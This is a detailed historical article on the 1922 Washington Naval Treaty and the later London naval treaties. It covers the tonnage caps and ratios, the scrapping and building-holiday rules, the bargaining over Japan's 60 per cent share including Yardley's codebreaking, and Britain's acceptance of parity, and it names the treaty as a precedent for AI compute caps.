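# The Washington Naval Treaty and the interwar naval limits, as a precedent for caps on AI computing power

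## What did the five naval powers agree to limit in 1922?

In the Washington Naval Treaty, or Five-Power Treaty, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their navies. Their delegates signed it in Washington on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923, when the five governments deposited their ratifications. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers each power could own, limited the size of any single warship, and halted almost all new battleship building for ten years. The London treaties of 1930 and 1936 extended limits to other kinds of warship, and the caps on total battleship tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936. Writers on AI policy now cite the treaty as a precedent in arguments over legal limits on the computing power companies use to train advanced AI models.

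Earlier talks on limiting arms had achieved little. Charles Evans Hughes, President Warren Harding's Secretary of State, recalled in the opening speeches of *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had ended in resolutions that called limits desirable but bound nobody. Nakatani (2021), in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, describes the 1922 agreement as the first naval disarmament treaty to limit the great powers' largest warships in practice.

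### What battleships were for, and why navies counted tons

Battleships and battlecruisers were together called capital ships. A battleship was a large armoured ship with heavy guns for fighting other battleships. A battlecruiser had comparable guns but gave up some armour for speed. Governments owned capital ships to win or deter battles between whole fleets. According to a blog essay, Friar Musings' *Naval Treaties* (2026), American and Japanese naval strategy both drew on Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American officer and historian who held that a single decisive battle would give the winner control of the sea. Whoever controlled the sea could move troops and trade across it and stop an enemy from doing the same.

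Smaller warships could not win control of the sea, because a capital ship, with its bigger guns and thicker armour, could destroy them at little risk to itself. Leo Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, made this case to the House of Commons on 3 August 1921. He cited the First World War battles of Coronel, the Falkland Islands and Jutland, and called the capital ship "still the basis on which sea power ultimately rests" (Hansard, 1921).

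British newspapers were asking at the time whether submarines and aeroplanes had made capital ships obsolete. Amery answered that submarines sacrifice speed and protection for concealment, which new detection methods had already made less effective. He said no aircraft had yet proved able to hit a moving target under fire with anything heavier than the shells that a modern capital ship's armour could already resist. He added that several official inquiries had not overturned the case for the capital ship, which somewhat overstated the support from the latest one. A sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence had examined the question early in 1921 and reached no firm conclusions, according to the naval history website Navy General Board.

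If capital ships decided wars at sea, their combined weight was a workable measure of a navy's strength. A warship's tonnage is its displacement, the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Guns, armour and engines are all heavy, so adding more of any of them requires a heavier ship, and tonnage roughly tracks fighting power. Hughes told the conference that his naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of relative strength, since a navy's smaller ships should be in reasonable proportion to it.

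The treaty limited tonnage without adjusting for a ship's age, although age mattered a great deal in 1921. Naval architects had learned from the Battle of Jutland, which the British and German fleets fought in the North Sea on 31 May 1916. Amery warned that the ships America and Japan were then building could destroy any earlier design with shellfire that reached its magazines. The treaty's drafters listed "pre-Jutland" and "post-Jutland" ships in separate columns of their schedules, but they counted a ton the same in both.

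### The building race, 1916 to 1921

The German navy, Britain's great rival before the war, was gone by mid-1919. Its crews scuttled most of the fleet held by the British at Scapa Flow on 21 June. The new naval race was between Britain, the United States and Japan, which had just fought on the same side. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, Somogyi and Blanton (2022) write that Britain saw no serious threat in France or Italy but worried about Japan and the United States, which had kept building capital ships after the armistice.

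*Building a Navy ‘Second to None’* (Beiriger, 2017) traces the American naval programme to 1915, when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, Britain tightened its restrictions on neutral trade, and American protests to both governments achieved little. President Woodrow Wilson, who had shown little interest in the navy until then, toured the Midwest early in 1916 to argue for a larger one. In St. Louis he said it ought to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", then withdrew the phrase in a letter to an alarmed senator. The House of Representatives voted for five battlecruisers and no battleships. After several British battlecruisers sank at Jutland, the Senate put the battleships back. The act that Wilson signed in August 1916 provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers within three years. The Senate committee's bill set aside $319 million for the navy in the first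 year, compared with $149 million in the previous year's naval bill, and an estimated $488 million for the next two years.

War with Germany then interrupted the work, as the navy turned to destroyers and other anti-submarine craft. By November 1921 American yards had finished one of the sixteen ships, and some of the other fifteen were at least 60 per cent complete. The fifteen had already cost more than $330 million, an average of about $22 million each, and would have totalled 618,000 tons.

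Japan was building towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which the Diet, its parliament, had approved, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. Friar Musings reports that the vice-minister of finance, Nishihara Hajime, warned the navy minister that construction alone would take 20 to 30 per cent of the national budget, and that running the finished fleet would take a similar share. Friar Musings is a thin source for such a large figure, but a press cable of the time is consistent with it. Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that the Diet had passed a budget which gave half the national revenue to armaments, which would include spending on the army. Members attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it increasingly hard to make a living.

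In March 1922, the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had stopped building new capital ships at the Armistice and had scrapped or otherwise disposed of nearly 2.5 million tons of warships since the war (Hansard, 1922). Britain started again in 1921 with four battlecruisers. They were to carry 16-inch guns because every American and Japanese capital ship begun since the British *Hood* had guns of that size. Amery presented the battlecruisers as replacements for worn-out ships and denied any element of competition.

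He said less about money. In May he had declined to publish each ship's estimated cost before the Admiralty had accepted tenders (Hansard, 1921), and the figures he gave in August covered only the first year, about £2.1 million for the four. Navy General Board reports that the Admiralty had wanted eight ships, and that in March 1921 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, allowed it starting funds for four, £15 million out of an estimated total of £75 million. Two months later the Treasury told every department that the cost of ordinary government services had to fall from £603 million to £490 million in a year, according to a report by the government's committee on spending cuts, reproduced by the Comms Museum. The £75 million equalled about 15 per cent of that yearly target, though it would have been spent over several years.

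Ministers' statements to their parliaments about rival fleets could be unreliable. Amery said that Japan had eight post-Jutland capital ships, one complete and the others under construction, not just planned. But the American proposal three months later listed two of the eight, the *Atago* and the *Takao*, as not yet laid down, with only some of their material assembled. Amery also thought it unlikely that any great power would offer to scrap ships it was already building, but on 12 November Hughes offered to scrap all fifteen that the United States was building.

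### The caps

After some three months of bargaining the five powers settled on two kinds of limit. A quantitative limit caps a navy's total tonnage in a class of ship. A qualitative limit caps the size or gun calibre (the width of the barrel) of any one ship. The official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives these totals:

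| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons | Capital ships possible at 35,000 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |

The treaty's capital-ship limits were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, though historians usually give the last two figures as 1.75. Article IV allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each, a third of the 525,000 tons it allowed the United States and Britain each. The 1.75 figure fits an American and British limit of 500,000 tons, which Somogyi and Blanton give. The French and Italian share was larger for aircraft carriers, at about 2.2 on the same scale.

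The ceilings on single ships applied to all five powers alike:

| Class | Largest ship | Largest gun | Cap on the navy's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Yes |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, with up to two of 33,000 | 8 inches | Yes |
| Any other warship, such as a cruiser | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No |

The treaty's definitions determined which ships counted towards its limits. For ships built after 1922, a capital ship was any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A small cruiser with a 9-inch gun would therefore count towards the capital ship total. An aircraft carrier was a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively for carrying aircraft, so smaller carriers did not count towards the carrier total. Each power could also convert two capital ships that it would otherwise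 have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, provided that it stayed within its carrier total.

The treaty let a navy build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could pay for. Hughes's opening proposal had set total tonnages for cruisers and destroyers together (450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 270,000 for Japan) and for submarines (90,000, 90,000 and 54,000), all in the proportion 5:5:3, but the treaty included none of these limits. When France deposited its ratification in 1923, its representative put on record that the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not extend to other classes. The treaty did not limit aircraft either. The American delegation had proposed no limit on them because navies could easily adapt some commercial types.

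Other articles closed loopholes in the caps. Shipyards in the five countries could not build warships above the treaty's size limits for governments outside it. The parties could not sell or give warships to foreign navies. In peacetime, they could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. Article XIX also barred new fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific.

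### Standard displacement

A cap in tons needs an agreed way of weighing ships, and before 1922 each navy had its own. A warship's weight also changes from day to day as it uses up fuel, shells and stores. The treaty therefore measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of the complete ship with its crew, engines, guns, ammunition, provisions, fresh water for the crew and everything else it would carry to war, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. It used the English ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms, so the ceiling of 35,000 tons was 35,560 metric tons.

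Because the treaty did not count fuel in a ship's tonnage, a navy that expected to fight far from home could give its ships large fuel tanks without the fuel counting toward its allowance.

The new measure applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Older ships kept the tonnage rating their own navy had given them, with metric figures converted into English tons. Because navies had measured tonnage in different ways, comparisons between the fleet totals in the 1922 lists are approximate.

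The 35,000-ton ceiling was low compared with what the yards were then building. Amery put twelve ships in the American programme at more than 43,000 tons each. Britain could keep *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, only because the treaty listed it by name among the ships to be retained.

### Scrapping, replacement and the building holiday

The treaty named every capital ship that each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, built or under construction. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other fittings, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target. The treaty listed 28 American ships to scrap at once. Thirteen of these were unfinished, and two of the thirteen, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, became aircraft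 carriers instead. *Naval Treaties* (2012), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, puts the capital-ship tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

After that, a power could add a capital ship only by replacing an old one. The old ship had to have been complete for twenty years, but because a large warship takes about three years to build, work on its replacement could begin after seventeen. If a ship sank by accident, its owner could replace it immediately. The powers also restricted the rebuilding of old ships, since a navy could otherwise have turned them into new battleships piece by piece. An owner could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but could not change the side armour or the main guns. France and Italy had more freedom to change both, and Britain could finish work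 it had already begun on the *Renown*.

The treaty added a building holiday to the twenty-year rule. With some exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship before 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. Britain could immediately build two new ships of 35,000 tons, and would scrap four old ones when they were ready. France and Italy, whose ships were older and fewer, could lay down new tonnage in 1927 and 1929. The United States could finish two *West Virginia*-class battleships already under construction, and would then give up the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*.

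### The permitted fleets and the actual ones

At the maximum size of 35,000 tons per ship, a total of 525,000 tons allowed fifteen ships, 315,000 allowed nine and 175,000 allowed five. The schedules for the three largest navies list every future ship at 35,000 tons. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their allowances as they liked, so either could have built seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000.

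The fleets that the powers kept in 1922 looked different.

| Power | Capital ships retained in 1922 | Tonnage | Share, with the United States at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 5.0 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 5.8 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 3.0 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 2.2 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 1.8 |

The treaty gives the tonnage of the French and Italian fleets in metric tons, as 221,170 and 182,800, and the table converts these figures. The American printing of the treaty, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States), has the same five totals.

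Japan's tonnage almost exactly matched the treaty ratio, and Italy's was close. Britain was well above the United States, and France well above Italy, though the ratio made each pair equal. The new ships the treaty permitted would narrow the gap between Britain and the United States but not close it. Once both navies had completed those ships and scrapped the old ones they were due to replace, Britain would have 20 capital ships totalling 558,950 tons and the United States 18 totalling 525,850. In January 1923, an American naval officer complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* that the British advantage amounted to practically one capital ship. Both fleets would also exceed the cap of 525,000 tons. The treaty allowed this because the cap in Article IV applied only to "replacement tonnage", the new ships that would eventually replace the old, while the retained ships were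 listed by name.

The ratio was therefore a target, and the treaty's schedules show that the powers planned to reach it slowly. Replacement would begin in 1931, and the American and British fleets would each come down to fifteen ships in 1936, nearly half of them old. The British schedule, which ibiblio reproduces, continues to 1942. In that year the last two new ships would enter service, and Britain would scrap the two ships it had been allowed to build in the 1920s, which would be only 17 years old. The American, British and Japanese navies would then have fifteen, fifteen and nine ships of 35,000 tons each, matching the treaty's total tonnages exactly for the first time.

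The treaty's limits could expire six years before the fleets were due to meet them. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If any power gave notice by the end of 1934, the treaty would end on that date. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, but they all had to meet in conference within a year of the notice taking effect.

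Two other articles allowed the powers to revisit or suspend the treaty's terms before 1936. Under Article XXI, a power could call the others to a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The United States also had to convene a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The others could then do the same if they consulted and failed to agree on a temporary arrangement.

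### Later conferences

- **1927, Geneva.** The United States, Britain and Japan tried to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to take part, and the three could not agree on how to distribute the tonnage.
- **1930, London.** All five powers signed a treaty on 22 April. Article 1, in the text of NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the building holiday through 1936, and other parts set limits on cruisers and destroyers. Most of the treaty was to run until 31 December 1936, with a new conference due in 1935, under Article 23 as the National Library of New Zealand reproduces it.
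- **1935–36, London.** Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed a new agreement in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. It kept limits on the size and guns of single ships and, in the text of NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, raised the age at which a capital ship counted as old from 20 years to 26.

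## How were the ratios bargained, and did reading Japan's telegrams decide them?

The United States, Britain and Japan settled their battleship ratio between 12 November and 15 December 1921, and Italy and France accepted their shares within days. Meanwhile, American codebreakers were reading telegrams between Tokyo and the Japanese delegation in Washington. Their chief, Herbert Yardley, later claimed that this had decided Japan's share, and histories published by American government agencies often agree with him. The conference papers suggest that reading the telegrams helped Hughes hold out for 60 per cent, but that he would probably have got it anyway.

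### Hughes's opening offer

Hughes chaired the conference, and the delegates expected him to follow President Harding's welcome with another speech of the same kind. He offered instead to scrap all fifteen capital ships that the United States was building, then named the British and Japanese ships that he wanted scrapped in return. The schedules in Harding and Hughes add up as follows:

| Power | New ships to scrap or cancel | Old ships to scrap | Tonnage given up | Ships kept | Tonnage kept |
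|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 | 604,450 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 | 299,700 |

Japan would also drop its plans for eight more ships it had not begun. Together the three navies would give up 1,878,043 tons. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) gives the usual count of 66 ships. The schedules list 70, and the difference seems to be the four battlecruisers that Britain had ordered but not laid down. The tonnage total still includes their 172,000 tons.

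The Manawatu Times' *Capital Ships* (1921) reported that Britain would keep more tonnage than the United States because its ships were older, and that the negotiators treated the two fleets as equal in value. Hughes proposed limiting the fleets that would eventually replace them to 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 tons for Japan.

Hughes had kept the plan secret, which put the other delegations at a disadvantage. Arthur Balfour, who led the British, had to work out his country's policy while he sat waiting to reply, according to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The admirals had no time to organise against the plan, and Ernest May writes in the foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that its instant popularity left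 them powerless. They had more say at later conferences, which he thinks partly explains why those conferences made slower progress.

Publishing the whole offer also made it harder to refuse. If Hughes had made it privately, Britain or Japan could have turned it down and blamed the general difficulty of disarmament. Once the newspapers had printed the list, a government that refused would have had to tell its taxpayers which battleships it wanted them to keep paying for, when the United States had just offered to write off more than $330 million. Both governments bargained over changes to the American list, and neither proposed a rival plan.

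According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Harding also wanted a plan drastic enough to prove his sincerity, so that Congress would support him if other powers balked. Maurer and Maurer report that a month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would talk patiently to the other powers first and race them if they refused.

That threat was weaker than it sounded. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, writes that the administration seriously doubted whether Congress would vote the money even to finish the fifteen ships that Hughes was offering to give up.

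### Japan's claim to 70 per cent

Balfour and the Japanese navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the proposal in principle at the next session, on 15 November. Within days Katō told the press that Japan's geographical position justified slightly more than 60 per cent of American tonnage. His naval experts wanted 70 per cent, and a special navy committee had resolved in July that Japan "absolutely requires" at least that much.

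The figure came from war plans. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, explains in Goldstein and Maurer's collection that Japanese staff officers had obtained an American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. They concluded that the American fleet would need to be at least one and a half times as strong as Japan's to advance into the western Pacific and cut off Japanese trade. If Japan had 60 per cent of American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of its own, large enough for the offensive by this calculation. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large, which was too small. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to the minister, believed that American planners had made the same calculation and were insisting on 60 per cent for that reason.

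The gap between 60 and 70 per cent was small in ships. Under the final American limit of 525,000 tons, 70 per cent would have given Japan 367,500 tons, and 60 per cent gave it 315,000. The difference of 52,500 tons equalled one and a half battleships of the maximum size.

Hughes refused to discuss what Japan needed and explained why in a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that he had taken existing strength as it stood, including the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than selecting a ratio for Japan. On that basis, he said, Japan was nearer to 50 per cent than to 60. He argued that any higher claim based on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean a return to competitive building.

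Japan's tonnage as a share of America's depended heavily on which ships counted. If only finished ships counted, Hughes's own schedules put Japan at about 63 per cent, or about 68 per cent with the new battleship *Mutsu*. If every ship due for scrapping counted at its full weight, Japan had about 56 per cent, including two ships it had not laid down. Buckley cites an estimate that Japan would have reached 90 per cent by 1928 if all three powers had completed their programmes, though Japan would first have had to pay for the eight ships it had only planned. Stopping at once, with credit for unfinished ships, suited the United States, which had fifteen under construction.

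Naval experts from the three countries met to check the calculations. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes's account of the outcome to the French ambassador on 5 December. The experts had no important disagreement about the figures, he said, but disagreed about whether to count unfinished ships. The American government could not ignore ships on which it had already spent so much, so the question went back to Hughes, Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō.

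Katō had already begun to look for a compromise. He spoke privately to Balfour on 1 December and met both men the next day. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes. Katō still believed that Japan deserved 70 per cent, but he did not want to argue the technical case. He asked how he could justify conceding 60 to his own people. He suggested that the United States might agree not to strengthen its bases and fortifications in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan would do the same in Formosa and other islands. Even then, he added, he would have considerable difficulty in accepting 60 per cent.

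Hughes replied that he had already offered so much that he could not keep making concessions. He said he might consider the freeze on bases if Japan accepted both the American naval proposal and a four-power treaty on the Pacific. Around 10 December the Japanese government agreed to 60 per cent.

### The *Mutsu*

Japan still wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as a ship launched but not finished. Katō told him on 2 December that the battleship had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under its own power, and had been commissioned two days before. By that account, the Japanese navy commissioned it more than two weeks after Hughes's speech. Katō said scrapping it would be very unpopular in Japan.

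Hughes, Balfour and Katō settled the matter at a long meeting on 13 December, according to *Disarmament*, a press report cabled from Washington the next day. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*, a much older and smaller ship. This created a new imbalance, because Japan had two battleships with 16-inch guns, the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu*, while the United States had finished only the *Maryland* and Britain had none.

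The conference was meant to stop construction, but it allowed the United States and Britain four new battleships in return for letting Japan keep one. The United States could complete the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*. Britain had no comparable ship under construction, so it won the right to build two from scratch, which became the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. That gave the United States three ships with 16-inch guns, and Britain and Japan two each.

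The bargain also raised the American and British limits from 500,000 tons to 525,000 and the Japanese limit from 300,000 to 315,000, which kept the ratio at 5:5:3. The increase probably explains why historians still give the French and Italian shares as 1.75, which was correct against the original 500,000-ton limits.

### France, Italy and the submarines

Hughes had left France and Italy out of the first round because, unlike the United States, Britain and Japan, they could not continue competitive building. On 15 December he offered them 175,000 tons each. Joel Blatt writes in Goldstein and Maurer's collection that American experts had at first put France level with Japan, but that Britain wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. Japan's 315,000 tons and France's 175,000 came to 490,000, below Britain's 525,000.

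The French delegation asked for 350,000 tons, enough to replace ten battleships over twenty years. The next day, Hughes wrote directly to the French premier, Aristide Briand. He argued that 175,000 tons was generous, because France would have only 102,000 if it reduced its fleet by about 40 per cent, as the three larger powers were doing. He added that the success of the conference now depended on France, and that it should be rebuilding the country instead of building battleships. Blatt reads this as a scarcely veiled threat from France's largest creditor. Briand accepted on 18 December, provided the ratio did not extend to smaller ships. *Naval Ratio*, a press report on the correspondence, treated this condition as a setback for the whole conference.

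French ministers cared little about battleships. Their navy had postponed battleship construction more than a year before the conference, and Briand thought 350,000 tons excessive. On 26 December the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, told the national defence council that he would not spend a centime on the 175,000 tons that France had just won. But French delegates feared that the other powers would apply a low battleship ratio to cruisers and submarines too. France wanted those ships to control the western Mediterranean and protect the troop route from North Africa, above all against Italy.

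Italy wanted parity with France at the lowest possible tonnage, and got it in battleships. Briand had promised the Italian delegate, Carlo Schanzer, that he would not object, as long as smaller ships remained a separate question. France expected to stay ahead in practice because Italy could not afford to match it.

The dispute over smaller ships reached its height on 22 December. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, the United States wanted ratios for them, and Italy wanted as many as France. Hughes demanded to know against whom France meant to use its submarines. Albert Sarraut, who had taken over the French delegation, asked him against whom the Americans and British meant to use 525,000 tons of battleships.

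France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, as much as Hughes had proposed for the United States or Britain, and 330,000 tons of other light ships. At the council meeting on 26 December, the finance minister, Paul Doumer, asked whether the navy really intended to build so much. Guist'hau called the figures indispensable, and the government told its delegates not to lower them because it was certain parliament would reject a treaty that did. Britain would not accept the French figures and in turn refused any limit on the total tonnage of cruisers and other light ships. Hughes had planned to cap whole navies, but the cap now covered only battleships and aircraft carriers.

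### The telegrams from Tokyo

Herbert Yardley learned codebreaking as a State Department clerk. In 1917 he submitted a 100-page memorandum on how to break the department's own codes, according to a Department of Defense history. After the war he ran a civilian bureau for the State Department and the army, which shared the cost. Spyscape's *Flush With Intrigue*, a popular account, reports that Western Union and other cable companies secretly gave the bureau copies of foreign telegrams. Yardley and his assistant, Frederick Livesey, broke a Japanese diplomatic code in about five months. A U.S. Army history credits the bureau with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over the few months around the conference.

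Yardley's bureau could intercept the key instructions Tokyo sent to Washington, and Britain could not. Ferris rates Britain's codebreakers more highly, and they could read the main Japanese codes, but these instructions went straight to Washington over Pacific and American lines that Britain could not tap. Yardley's staff could rarely read secret British messages, however. Hughes therefore knew a good deal about Katō's instructions and very little about Balfour's.

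Yardley printed the most important telegrams in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber*, in 1931. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo instructed its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain, and set out how far they could retreat:

1. They should continue to ask for 70 per cent.
2. If that proved impossible, they should try for 65 per cent.
3. If they had to accept 60 per cent, they should obtain a guarantee that the powers would reduce their Pacific defences or at least leave them as they were.
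4. They should avoid a fourth and last position as far as possible.

A further telegram of 10 December told Japan's delegates to accept 60 per cent. Yardley compared the American negotiators to a stud poker player who knows his opponent's hidden card, and wrote that they only had to "mark time".

### Would Japan have accepted 60 per cent anyway?

The CIA's *Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, a review of David Kahn's biography of Yardley, follows Kahn closely. It reports that Hughes used the decrypted telegrams to extract the ratio from Japan and that Yardley received the Distinguished Service Medal. Ferris agrees that the telegrams helped push Japan down to its minimum, but he thinks 5:5:3 might have emerged without them, because the United States and Britain both demanded it from a strong position and the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. According to Times Higher Education's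 *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (2005), Kahn concedes that the newspaper had reported a coming change in Japan's position but still credits the codebreakers.

Kahn has a point, since a newspaper might have been wrong or misled by a Japanese official. Hughes had read the instructions themselves, so he could refuse a compromise with much less fear of wrecking the conference.

The dates suggest that this advantage was short-lived. Hughes publicly proposed 60 per cent on 12 November and called it "essential" in his telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo later that month, before Tokyo sent its list of fallback positions. On 2 December, four days after Tokyo sent the list, Katō told Hughes in person that a freeze on Pacific bases would help him to accept 60 per cent, which was the third position on the list. Hughes could still learn from the telegrams that Tokyo had authorised this position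 and that Katō's remaining "difficulty" was partly a bargaining tactic, but he already knew the terms of a possible deal.

Hughes also made the concessions Japan asked for. Japan got a freeze on bases, although it did not cover Hawaii, and kept the *Mutsu*. If reading the telegrams changed the result, it was most likely by stopping Hughes from settling at 65 per cent. Under the final limits, the difference between 65 and 60 per cent was 26,250 tons, or three-quarters of a battleship.

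Japan had strong reasons to settle. Katō Tomosaburō had designed the eight-eight programme, but as early as February 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Diet that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. An American critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) wrote that Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy. That is probably too high, since press reports in 1921 gave the same share for all Japanese armaments, but the burden was clearly severe. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister after Hara Kei's assassination in November 1921, told the Diet that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and keep a little money in reserve. Ferris thinks Japan would have fallen well behind the United States and Britain in a continued race, in which case 60 per cent was more than it could have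 secured by building.

According to Asada, Katō Tomosaburō decided to accept the American proposal as soon as he heard it. He wanted better relations with the United States and believed that avoiding war through diplomacy was "the essence of national defence". He also thought that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more to Japan than a few points of the ratio. Through a private channel to his vice-minister, Ide Kenji, he won the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, who had beaten the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905 and whom the navy revered. If Asada is right, Katō spent those weeks bargaining over what Japan would receive for accepting 60 per cent. He might still have taken 65 if Hughes had offered it, so reading the telegrams could have saved Hughes from an unnecessary concession.

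The strongest opposition came from Katō Kanji, a member of Navy Minister Katō's own delegation. He argued that a sovereign country had a right to a navy as large as anyone's, so accepting 70 per cent was already the most Japan could concede. He also drew the opposite lesson from American wealth. He argued that the United States could turn its industry to building warships once a war began, whereas Japan had to have its fleet ready beforehand. He saw the proposal as Anglo-American coercion, but the minister told Tokyo that this view was a fantasy.

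When argument failed, Katō Kanji ordered the delegation's telegraph officer to send the Naval General Staff a dissent without the knowledge of the minister, Katō Tomosaburō. Katō Kanji's confidant, Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa, had drafted it. The dissent changed nothing because the minister had already secured Tokyo's agreement. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, an observer saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". The Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan and the World* (1922) reported that Katō Tomosaburō, after returning home, praised Hughes's proposal to the cabinet as the "most statesmanlike coup ever made by any nation".

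### Yardley's book in Japan

In 1929 the new Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, cut off the bureau's funds because, in his view, gentlemen did not read each other's mail. Yardley, out of work and short of money, published *The American Black Chamber* in 1931. The NSA's introduction to its *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* describes serious damage to the communications security of many countries, including the United States.

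The publishers of the *Osaka Mainichi* newspaper released a Japanese translation the same year, with a subtitle about how America had stolen secret diplomatic telegrams. It sold about 33,000 copies, nearly twice as many as the original sold in the United States. Japanese readers learned that Hughes had known their delegates' instructions, and Yardley assured them that this was why Japan had got only 60 per cent. The translation appeared a year after a bitter dispute in Tokyo over the London treaty of 1930. It gave Katō Kanji's supporters new evidence for his charge since 1921 that the United States had imposed an unfair treaty on Japan.

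## Why did Britain accept equality with the United States?

Britain gave up its claim to naval superiority in two stages. In 1920 the government made equality with the strongest foreign navy its policy, because it could not afford to outbuild the United States. In 1922 it signed a treaty that made equality binding in battleships and aircraft carriers. The British admirals at Washington did not contest equality, but they opposed the ten-year halt in building, and the Cabinet overruled them on the halt.

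### From two powers to one

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, which aimed to keep its fleet at least as strong as the next two navies combined. The Admiralty later explained that governments had left the United States out of this comparison because it was so far from Europe. Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, wanted to keep that exception after the First World War. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a dissertation based on Cabinet and Admiralty papers, quotes his advice to Lloyd George in July 1919 that Britain should publicly adopt a two-power standard "excluding the United States" and privately make sure that its fleet never fell below the American one.

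On 17 March 1920 Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty and the minister responsible for the navy, told the Commons that the fleet "should not be inferior in strength to the navy of any other Power". This became known as the one-power standard. Long presented it as a minimum, but in an unpublished statement that year the Admiralty admitted that a fleet as large as any other single power's was "the utmost we can hope for in the near future" (quoted by Brian McKercher in Goldstein and Maurer's collection). *Two-Power Standard Abandoned* (Evening Post, 1921) reported that the London press was describing the new standard as official by July 1921.

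### The quarrel at Paris, 1919

A year before Long's speech, Britain had fought hard against equality. At the end of the war it had 42 capital ships and the United States had 16, but the American building programme of 1916 would put the United States ahead in modern ships by 1924. President Wilson then asked Congress for a second programme of the same size. His navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, told a congressional committee that approval would help Wilson at the peace conference in Paris.

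Wilson also wanted "freedom of the seas", a rule that would let neutral countries trade in wartime. Britain would have lost the right to blockade an enemy, and Lloyd George thought the blockade of Germany had done almost as much as the armies to defeat it. He told Wilson's envoy, Edward House, that Britain "would spend her last guinea" to keep a navy superior to the American one. House passed on Wilson's threat to build the strongest navy that American resources allowed. The two sides left the question of freedom of the seas open, and Wilson later dropped it.

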